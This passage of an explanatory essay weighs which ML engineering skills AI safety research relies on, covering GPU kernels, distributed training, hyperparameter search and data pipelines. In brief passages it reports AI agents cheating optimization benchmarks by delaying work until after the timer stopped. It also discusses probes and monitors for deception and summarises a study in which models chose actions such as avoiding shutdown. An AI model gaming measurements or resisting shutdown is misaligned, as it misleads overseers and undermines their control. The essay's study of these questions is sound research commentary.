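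Even a kernel that doesn't cheat the test can get an inflated score if the program it is compared with is slow. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench with two changes. They switched on a standard PyTorch setting that sends matrix multiplications to the tensor cores and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The average speed-up for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The PyTorch setting alone affected 21.2% of problems, and the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%.

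However, 0.88 understates how useful the model would be, because anyone who got a slow kernel would discard it and keep the PyTorch version. METR accounts for this by counting a failed attempt as a speed-up of 1, while Zhang and colleagues include the slow kernels in their average. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. The models also had to write each kernel without feedback from running it, although Zhang and colleagues took the best of five tries. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.60 under these conditions, but on D2K-Bench, where it could test and revise its kernels, they were about 25 times as fast as PyTorch. The tasks also differ, so the two scores are hard to compare.

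Comparing a kernel with the roofline limit avoids some of these problems. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between an AI-written kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how close it came to the limit. A kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take ten times longer than the chip requires. *KernelShift* (2026) found something similar for processors other than GPUs. In two popular libraries, the experts' code reached only 7–8% of the theoretical limit, and the best agents reached two to three times that. In a third library, the experts' code had reached 43%, and no agent matched it.

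*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists a 399-fold speed-up on a separate kernel task. No program can run faster than the chip's limit, so unless the model found a way to do less work, the starting code must have run at under 0.3% of the possible speed, which is far slower than any code used to run a frontier model.

### Which safety work needs new kernels?

Safety researchers can use existing kernels without writing any, so a model that is bad at writing kernels mainly affects projects that need a new one.

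Much interpretability research starts by reading out a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text. Standard tools are enough for this, since PyTorch lets a researcher attach a short function to any layer to copy its activations as the model runs. The hard part at scale is storage. A layer that produces 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes each, yields about 16 terabytes for a billion tokens. Storing that much data is a data engineering problem that faster arithmetic wouldn't make easier.

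Fast kernels can even make some research harder. A researcher who wants to see which tokens a model attends to needs the table of attention weights, but FlashAttention never stores it. Researchers usually switch back to the slower standard code, which common libraries still include. That code may need too much memory for very long passages, in which case the researcher might want a new kernel that computes a summary of the weights as it runs.

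Monitoring that uses little compute mostly doesn't need new kernels. One method is a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's activations to estimate whether, say, the model is being deceptive. A basic probe on 8,192 activations multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations per token. A model with 70 billion parameters already does about 140 billion, so making the probe ten times faster would make no noticeable difference.

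Other monitors are language models themselves, and running them adds a real cost. But they can use the same serving software and kernels as any other language model. Faster kernels therefore make both the monitors and the agents they watch cheaper to run, so monitoring remains about the same share of the total cost.

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case where safety researchers did need new kernels. They break a model's activations down into many features, ideally ones a person can understand, with only a few active at a time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Ordinary matrix multiplication would have spent nearly all its time multiplying by zero, so the team wrote kernels that skip the zeros. Each training step involves six large multiplications of similar size, and five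 of them can skip almost all of their work, so in theory training gets up to six times faster. The kernels also saved memory, which mattered at that size.

OpenAI needed custom kernels to train autoencoders at very large scale, and it released them, so many others can reuse one team's work. Researchers have trained many smaller autoencoders with plain PyTorch. This fits the idea that safety research rarely uses kernel writing but occasionally can't do without it, though three examples are too few to show how rarely.

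AI models could also change who can fill such a need. METR notes that human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one only pays off for large amounts of computing. Optimizing a task with o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours on one H100 GPU. A small safety group that could not justify hiring a specialist might get a custom kernel this way, but it would lose that option if the models it uses were bad at writing kernels.

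## What does distributed training engineering contribute, and who uses it?

Training a large model takes far more memory than one GPU has, so even with faster kernels, engineers have to split the work across many GPUs. They decide which part of the job each GPU does, keep the GPUs from waiting for each other, and make sure that a hardware failure doesn't erase days of progress.

### Why training needs so much memory

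Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions layer by layer. A backward pass then goes back through the layers to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which measures how changing that parameter would affect the error. An algorithm called an optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter.

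Developers usually train in mixed precision, with 2-byte numbers for most of the arithmetic and 4-byte numbers where rounding errors would build up. Each parameter then takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the Adam optimizer's running averages. This count comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing the memory needed for training.

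A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. It actually needs more, because the GPUs also have to hold the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

### How engineers split the job

In data parallelism, every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. The GPUs then average their gradients through an all-reduce, an exchange that adds up numbers from all the GPUs and gives each one the total. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of N GPUs usually sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the gradients take up 6 gigabytes, so each GPU sends almost 12 gigabytes per step. That takes about a quarter of a second at 400 gigabits per second, a typical speed for a link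 between machines. Engineers can overlap much of this time with computation by starting the exchange before the backward pass has finished.

Plain data parallelism makes training faster but saves no memory, since every GPU stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO removes the duplicates by giving each GPU only a slice (a shard) of what it would otherwise store in full. This is what a 70-billion-parameter model needs on 64 GPUs, before activations:

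| What the GPUs split between them | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,120 GB |
| Optimizer states (Adam's averages and the precise copy) | 293 GB |
| Optimizer states and gradients | 155 GB |
| Optimizer states, gradients and parameters | 17.5 GB |

Only the last option fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU. However, the GPUs must collect each layer's parameters from each other before using that layer, and usually again in the backward pass, so they send about 50% more data than with plain data parallelism. PyTorch includes a version of this method, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), so a researcher can use it without writing communication code.

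Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies with its own part, and an all-reduce combines the partial results. The GPUs have to communicate this way in every layer, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs with especially fast links.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, with the first few layers on one GPU, the next few on another, and so on. The GPUs only send activations from one stage to the next, so slower links are enough. The drawback is that later stages are idle at the start of a step, and earlier stages are idle at the end of a pass.

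Suppose a simple pipeline has p stages, and engineers cut each step's data into m small batches that each take one unit of time per stage. The first batch reaches the last stage after p − 1 units, and the last stage then works for m units. The whole pass takes m + p − 1 units, so the share of time that each stage is idle is:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and 32 batches, the idle share is 7/39, or about 18%. With 128 batches it falls to about 5%, but if the batches get too small, each GPU works less efficiently. More complex schedules reduce the idle time by mixing forward and backward passes.

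Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative blocks (experts) in a layer and send each token to only a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so they have to send tokens to each other and return the results, which can take a lot of time. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a production model for which communication took up 43.6% of the forward pass during training.

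Engineers combine these methods. *PithTrain* (2026), which introduces a compact training framework, describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. The model's layers are split into four pipeline stages, and the eight GPUs in each stage divide the data and the experts among themselves.

### Utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so:

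utilization ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (seconds × GPUs × peak operations per second)

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters that each token uses. It also leaves out the arithmetic for attention, which becomes important for long passages.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 1,024 of them would need 9.6 days at full speed. If the run takes 24 days, its utilization is 40%. Raising that to 50% would save almost five days.

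Large training runs use only part of their GPUs' peak computing capacity and lose the rest to slow kernels, communication, idle pipeline stages and failures. ByteDance's MegaScale system used 55.2% of that capacity when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which collects figures from several large runs.

The choice of software alone can make a big difference. On the 120-billion-parameter model, *PithTrain* reports 32.3% utilization for its own framework and 21.6% for Megatron-LM on the same 32 GPUs. *Canzona* (2026), a paper on distributed optimizers, describes Megatron-LM as the de facto standard for training very large models. PithTrain's developers ran the comparison themselves, and Megatron-LM was slightly faster on another model.

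Some engineers invent new ways to split a model across GPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) tests one such method on 256 to 1,024 GPUs, with large models or stand-ins for them. The method was 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as an existing sharding system, but only 1.04 times as fast as PyTorch's FSDP in the one comparison with it. Small speedups matter to companies that train on thousands of GPUs for months.

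### What breaks in a large run

The GPUs in a training run depend on each other's results at every step, so one failure can stop all of them. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused 78% of them. Automated recovery still let Meta spend more than 90% of the time on useful training.

ByteDance's newer ByteRobust system kept 9,600 GPUs doing useful training 97% of the time over three months. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports 38,236 explicit failures in that period, or one every three and a half minutes. A single run would have had to recover from each failure in about six seconds to reach 97%, so the count probably covers many jobs.

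Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, saved copies of the parameters, the optimizer states and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. Saving too often also wastes time. If saving pauses training for c minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the system saves every T minutes, then:

share of time lost ≈ c/T + T/(2M)

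The loss is smallest when the time between saves is T = √(2cM), where c is the pause for each save and M is the average time between failures. With a one-minute pause and a failure every three hours, the system should save about every 19 minutes, and would still lose about 10.5% of its time. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes cutting the pause from 60 seconds to less than one in its reinforcement learning system. With a one-second pause and the same failure rate, the best interval would be about two and a half minutes and the loss about 1.4%.

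The formula leaves out the time to restart. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that just setting up communication between 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds. It estimates that a failure every three hours reduces utilization by 19%, even with a checkpoint every half hour. That roughly matches losing 15 minutes of work and spending 17 minutes on a restart each time.

Networks become a bigger problem as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each GPU's link to the network fails once every five years on average. Across all 100,000 links, the first failure would come after roughly 26 minutes. Links can also slow down without failing, which delays every GPU waiting for their data. In one study that the paper cites, slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average.

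Finding the cause of an anomaly takes experience. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that detects anomalies automatically but still relies on engineers to confirm the cause. Its developers have started trying language-model agents for this, and in their preliminary experience the agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes.

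### How well AI agents do this work

AI agents are already good at using existing training frameworks on a single machine. *PithTrain* tests Claude Opus 4.7 on three frameworks, using eight H100s. The model answered questions about the code, ran and profiled training jobs, and added four new model designs from published papers. It completed every task on all three attempts. Adding a design typically took between 40 minutes and a little over two hours.

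Making distributed training faster is harder. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models eight hours per task to speed up working code from official recipes. GPT-6 Astra sped up the code by more than 10% on 16 of 20 tasks. However, only four of the tasks involved training, none of those was pretraining, and they used 8 or 16 GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 has scores for only ten tasks, including two of the training tasks, because its API ended the others with an error about a possible safety policy violation.

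Speeding up training without changing its results was also harder for the models. Three of the 26 training submissions failed a check that compares signals such as the error and the gradients with those of the original code. Only one of the 104 other submissions failed its quality check. Qwen3.8-Max made one training task run 25% faster but got no credit because it failed the training check. A developer who missed such a mistake could waste a long run, so a person or another system would have to check the code carefully.

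*InfraRSI* (2026) reports larger gains with a system that guides a language model through repeated trial runs. Across four models on 8 or 16 GPUs, the system raised average utilization from 17.4% to 30.0%, while two more conventional coding agents reached about 25%. But these agents were mostly fixing badly tuned training set-ups. The biggest speed-up, 2.75 times, brought one model to only 17.6% utilization, so it must have started at about 6.4%. MegaScale reached 55.2%, but on different chips and models, so the figures are not directly comparable.

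Agents get much less feedback when optimizing distributed training than when optimizing kernels. *InfraRSI* reports 10 to 20 runs in a typical search, compared with hundreds or thousands for a kernel. Good predictions would help, but the language models' guesses about which changes would speed up training correlated negatively with the measured results. In one case, the language model expected a 2% gain from compiling the code, but the actual gain was 55%. Some agents also cheated, for example by delaying part of a training step's work until after the timer stopped.

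Writing communication code is closer to what designers of new training systems do. Ma and colleagues tested models on 101 tasks of this kind. On its first try, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 57.4% of them and came within 5% of the expert version's speed, or beat it, on 30.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cheaper model, reached 45.5% on the speed measure when it could revise its code until it had cost about as much as GPT-5.5's first try. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), 8 of Qwen3.8-27B's 11 programs ran faster than PyTorch's distributed version on 16 GPUs, while two other models' programs ran at 20–50% of the PyTorch version's speed.

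There is little public evidence about larger clusters, partly because tests take so much compute. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used more than 10,000 GPU-hours, or a handful of GPUs per run, for 150 runs on infrastructure tasks, ten of which were about training. Testing one agent for one day on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take 240,000 GPU-hours. Long tests also matter, because 135 of the 150 runs were still improving in the second half of their 12 or 24 hours.

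The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotes from companies. In an encouraging one, Anthropic says Claude found the debugging flag that was crashing tens of thousands of jobs. In a less encouraging case from *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a bug in an agent system's multi-GPU code sent 70 million pieces of text to a single GPU, which processed them for more than ten hours. The developers then added an agent that checks code before it runs, and it later caught the same mistake.

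### Which safety research needs it?

Safety researchers do train models from scratch, often to study how training data affects behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. Training each version took six to seven days on 32 H100s, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. By the 16-byte rule, the model needs only 27 gigabytes of memory before activations, so plain data parallelism would be enough.

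Other experiments are on a similar scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which adds written reflections to the training data to shape a model's character, trained models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studied how unsafe training images affect image generators, and each of its 21 original pretraining runs used one machine with eight GPUs. A series of small runs can still use a lot of compute in total. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which uses similar methods but isn't a safety study, took more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Each of its runs fitted on one eight-GPU machine, and only the 7-billion-parameter model needed sharding.

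These researchers need someone, or some model, that can set up an existing framework and fix it when it crashes, rather than a new form of parallelism or a system that survives a failure every three hours. Higher utilization would still help them. By the formula, the 1.7-billion-parameter runs had roughly 32–37% utilization. Reaching 50%, which might be possible by switching to a better framework, would cut each run from about six and a half days to four and a half.

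The savings are far larger for frontier developers. Training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days used about 21 million GPU-hours. Saving 1% of that would free enough compute for more than 40 of the 1.7-billion-parameter safety runs, though developers might not use it for safety research.

Post-training experiments can be even smaller. The safety training in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) took about ten hours on eight GPUs. But making a released frontier model safe means training that model at full size. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a second copy of the pretrained model on safety data, with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning pipeline, then combining what the two copies had learned. Safety teams that do this depend on the same kind of large-scale system as their capabilities colleagues, even if other engineers maintain it.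 These systems also have their own kinds of failure. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s reinforcement learning, 56% of software failures came from the part that generates the model's answers and 36% from the tools and sandboxes it uses.

Interpretability research on very large models needs several GPUs even when it involves no training. The weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes, so they fit on two 80-gigabyte GPUs with little room to spare. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, ran on 32 GPUs in tests by Wu and colleagues. A researcher who wants its activations has to collect them from the GPUs that hold the relevant layers. Existing serving software handles most of the splitting of a model across GPUs, but the researcher may have to modify it.

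Training a tool to interpret a large model can be a much bigger job. If OpenAI's 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 took 8,192 numbers per token as input (GPT-4's figure isn't public), it would have had about 260 billion parameters, and training it with Adam in mixed precision would have taken more than 4 terabytes of memory. A project of that size needs substantial distributed training, though on far fewer than tens of thousands of GPUs.

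Safety experiments may also be small because large ones are too expensive or too hard to set up. If so, safety researchers would use this skill more than they do now if those obstacles were removed. The small-scale result of Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment didn't hold up. Finding such failures earlier would take more large experiments, which an AI model that is good at distributed training could make easier to run. But the model couldn't supply the chips, and an outside group with 32 GPUs would still be limited to models of a few billion parameters when pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

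## What do architecture search, hyperparameter search and data pipelines contribute, and who uses them?

Kernels and distributed training make a given training run cheaper. Architecture search, hyperparameter search and data work change the run itself, so the same computing produces a better model. Architecture search means looking for a better layout of the model's calculations, and hyperparameter search means looking for better training settings.

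### Predicting large runs from small ones

Engineers try different learning rates on small models and predict which will work best at full size, because a developer can't try fifty of them on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

They usually base the prediction on a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as training uses more computing. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A common form is:

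loss = E + A / C^α

C is the amount of computing, and engineers fit E, A and α to the results of their small runs. In this formula, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the drop from the previous tenfold increase. The table applies the formula to two invented training recipes.

| Computing | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
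| 100 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.68 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 2.51 | 2.64 |

Recipe A's loss fell by 0.40 and then 0.30, so each drop is three-quarters of the one before. Recipe B's drops shrink faster, each to 0.7 times the one before. B has the lower loss in all three small trials, but A should do better in the large run. The forecast is sensitive to noise, though. If A's third result had been 2.92 instead of 2.90, its predicted loss at 10,000 would be 2.59. Real fits use many more runs for this reason.

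The best settings also change with the size of the model. The Adam optimizer moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so in a layer with 16 times as many inputs, the same learning rate can change the output about 16 times as much. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the learning rate of such layers by the increase in width. For example, if a rate of 0.016 works best at width 256, the rate at width 4,096 is 0.001. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

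*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains AI agents to do this kind of extrapolation, from experiments that need little compute to ones that need a lot. Before training, the agent justified its choices with vague references to the best earlier settings and didn't analyse the experiments.

### Successive halving

Small trials still add up. Suppose an engineer has 64 candidate settings, and it takes 64 units of computing to judge one of them properly. Running all 64 to the end would cost 4,096 units. Successive halving is a cheaper method that drops the weakest candidates early. (The original version keeps half of them in each round. This one keeps the best quarter and gives the survivors four times the budget.)

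| Round | Settings | Units for each | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The total is 256 units, a sixteenth of the full amount. If the survivors continue from their checkpoints instead of restarting, the total falls to 208.

Early rankings can be misleading. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and a run with a high learning rate may look poor until that happens. If the best setting has an 80% chance of surviving each of the three cuts, it has only a 51% chance of reaching the last round. A related method, Hyperband, reduces this risk by repeating the search with fewer candidates and longer first rounds.

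AI agents make the same mistake. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, found in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that OpenAI's Codex agent sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come all the way down. Agents also tested new optimizers without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, so they gave up on some ideas that the company thought might have worked. Stopping early can still help. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) claims that early stopping makes an agent's search up to 2.4 times as efficient, although this is its developers' own figure for one single-GPU benchmark.

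### How well AI agents search

Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) sorted the records by how original they were. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a schedule, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it about 1.5 times faster again.

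Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow to moderate. One of these agents found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR points out that the four look much like other recent records, so they don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

Early agents struggled to reproduce even known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) tested whether four models from early 2025 could match a record when given the code for the previous one. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With hints that included pseudocode and a short paper describing the change, the best result was 46%.

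Newer models do find improvements of their own. In July, METR (2026) reported six long agent runs that started from a recent record, and compared their cost-effectiveness with people's. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which by METR's estimate would buy little more than a 1% speed-up from a person. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero because their apparent gains were noise that disappeared when METR reran the code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. In most runs, 70–90% of the cost came from experiments rather than from running the language model.

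Prime Intellect used a different track of the contest, which fixes the architecture and data and counts training steps instead of time. In May 2026, Codex and Claude Code did about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude got the count down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents could read other people's public proposals and built heavily on them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

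Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Each run used eight H200s for up to about eight days. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the best human claim of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The stronger models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. They repeated tests that had borderline results with different random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one bad run, or blamed an idea for a crash caused by their own bug.

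These scores are from each model's best run, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. A run with fewer steps doesn't necessarily use less computation, because the time each step takes doesn't affect the score on this track.

If the task is only to choose settings, ordinary software does about as well as a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on a model with about 50 million parameters, giving each 24 hours of five-minute trials. TPE, a search algorithm from 2011, lowered the loss from 0.991 to 0.9768 by adjusting 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.6, which was free to rewrite the training code, reached 0.9770. A smaller language model that could only choose the 14 settings reached 0.9904, which was worse than choosing them at random.

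The best method combined another classical algorithm with Opus 4.6 and reached 0.9739. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model in place of Opus, it still reached 0.9766. Making a model bad at hyperparameter tuning would therefore probably slow its users very little, because they could use TPE, which is free software.

Agents seem more useful when they can also change the architecture. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The agents could combine existing components in 108,000 ways. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The 94% partly reflects which components were available, since including a few very bad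 ones would make architecture look more important.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) separated the two skills more directly on 20 scientific benchmarks. It ran Claude Opus 4.6 twice with the same budget, once unrestricted and once allowed only to tune settings. Tuning alone achieved a small fraction of the unrestricted agent's gain. On Mars-Bench, it achieved less than a tenth, because the unrestricted agent had replaced the main part of the model. Such replacements are less valuable in language-model training, where developers already start from a strong architecture.

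### Which gains hold up in larger models

The clearest success is Muon, a human-designed optimizer whose kernels appear in D2K-Bench. It began as the third record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The best public example from an agent involves a much smaller jump in model size. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days, and the agent found 20 changes that improved training. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster.

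The agents' speedrun results come from models with 124 million parameters, and Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that the methods would scale. METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. A trick that saves 2% on a tiny model might therefore save nothing on a large one. None of these experiments shows an agent finding an architecture or a setting that improved a frontier model, though companies may have better unpublished results.

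### How a data pipeline works

Collection often starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Software extracts the main text from each page and throws away menus and adverts.

Deduplication removes repeated pages, which waste computing and encourage the model to memorise them. Comparing every pair in a set of a billion pages would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids this by reducing each page to a short list of numbers. Any given number matches between two pages with probability s, where s is the pages' similarity (the number of short phrases they share, divided by the number in either). If the list has 100 numbers in 20 groups of five, and the software only compares pages that match on a whole group, then:

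chance of comparing a pair = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

Two pages with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.96% chance of being compared. With a similarity of 0.3, the chance is about 5%, so the software skips nearly all pointless comparisons.

Quality filtering then scores each remaining page, often with a small model trained to recognise useful text, and keeps the top share. Next, engineers choose a mixture of sources, using the same small trials and scaling laws as for other settings. They can't just use more of the best source, because repeating the same text many times eventually stops helping. They may also add synthetic data, such as web pages rewritten by a model or maths problems written by one.

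Better data can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. The 2024 paper DataComp-LM introduced DCLM, a public dataset of filtered web text, and reported training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. Its average score on 53 language tasks was similar to that of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, the DCLM model took 1.1 × 10²³ operations and Llama took 7.2 × 10²³, or 6.6 times as many. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the data, because Meta trained its small model far past the point where extra text helps much. A shorter run on Meta's own data might have scored nearly as well.

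### Do safety researchers need these skills?

Architecture search has the least obvious use in safety research, since most safety researchers study models that someone else designed. They do design some tools, such as sparse autoencoders. A team at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to sparse autoencoders to predict how their error would fall with more features.

Extrapolating from small to large models is more widely useful. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The main result of Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment, for example, partly failed to carry over to a larger model. Finding this out in advance requires testing the method at several model sizes, the same kind of trials that capabilities researchers run.

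Safety researchers also need hyperparameter tuning to compare methods fairly. Suppose two methods for reducing deception are equally good, and each run's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A researcher runs the old method once and tries the new one with 20 different settings that make no real difference. The best of 20 such results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method will appear about 5.6 points better on average. Conversely, a researcher who tests a good method only at the wrong learning rate may discard it, as the speedrun agents did with new optimizers.

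Tuning for such comparisons is usually a modest job, and standard software can do much of it. Predicting the right settings for a run thousands of times larger than any trial is harder, and mostly matters to companies that train frontier models. Their safety teams would also benefit from it when they test a method at full scale.

### Alignment Pretraining

The claim that safety researchers have little use for these skills is weakest for data work, because choosing training data can itself be a safety method. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model behaves worse if it is trained on a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their training data about AI.

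The first model trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating other pages. The third and fourth used the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction stories. In the third model's documents, AI systems faced with a high-stakes choice did the wrong thing, and in the fourth model's they did the right thing.

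In each of the test's 4,174 questions, the model had to choose between two actions. The bad action always had some appeal, such as letting the AI avoid being shut down. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

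| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Most of the difference remained after post-training. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time on questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

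After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI did better than the unfiltered one, which doesn't fit a simple story of models copying their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The method also lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the team added the documents. The team trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The models are also small, and choosing the right answer to a written question is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The post-training left out the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

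### Choosing data and processing it at scale

Tice and colleagues say they could concentrate on the safety question because others had already done the engineering. They didn't have to scrape the web or write a distributed training system. They contributed a blocklist, a set of questions and about 15 million synthetic documents generated with six existing models. In a project like theirs, choosing what goes into the data is quite separate from building a pipeline that can handle it.

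They also found that adding the documents late gave most of the benefit. Adding them throughout training lowered the rate of bad choices after post-training to 13.2%, and adding them only in an extra billion tokens at the end lowered it to 15.2%. A full run took about 20,000 H100-hours. At the same speed, a billion tokens would take fewer than 40 H100-hours, so a safety team with an existing model could try many versions of the documents without a large cluster.

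But the two kinds of work use much of the same code. A program that removes pages about misbehaving AI differs from one that removes badly written pages mostly in the list or classifier it applies, so it would be very hard to make a model bad at writing quality filters but good at writing safety filters. Developers can also use such filters to keep a skill out of a model.

Scale is a somewhat better dividing line. Suppose a filter runs a classifier with a billion parameters over every page. At two operations per parameter for each token, processing 500 billion tokens takes 10²¹ operations, or about 700 hours on one H100 at 40% utilization. That is small next to the 20,000 hours for training, so Tice and colleagues would gain little from a faster filter. A frontier developer who applied the same classifier to 200 trillion tokens of raw web text would need about 280,000 GPU-hours, and would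 have good reason to speed it up. A model that could write a filter but not make it run efficiently on thousands of machines would still be useful for most safety experiments of this size. It would be less useful to a frontier company's safety team that wanted to filter the full dataset, unless other engineers ran the filter for them.

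## Which engineering skills does safety research depend on?

Safety researchers do a lot of engineering, but most of it differs from the engineering behind a frontier training run. They tend to work with existing models, do small training runs and test a lot. Looking at the steps of actual projects makes it easier to see how much they depend on each skill.

### Four safety projects, step by step

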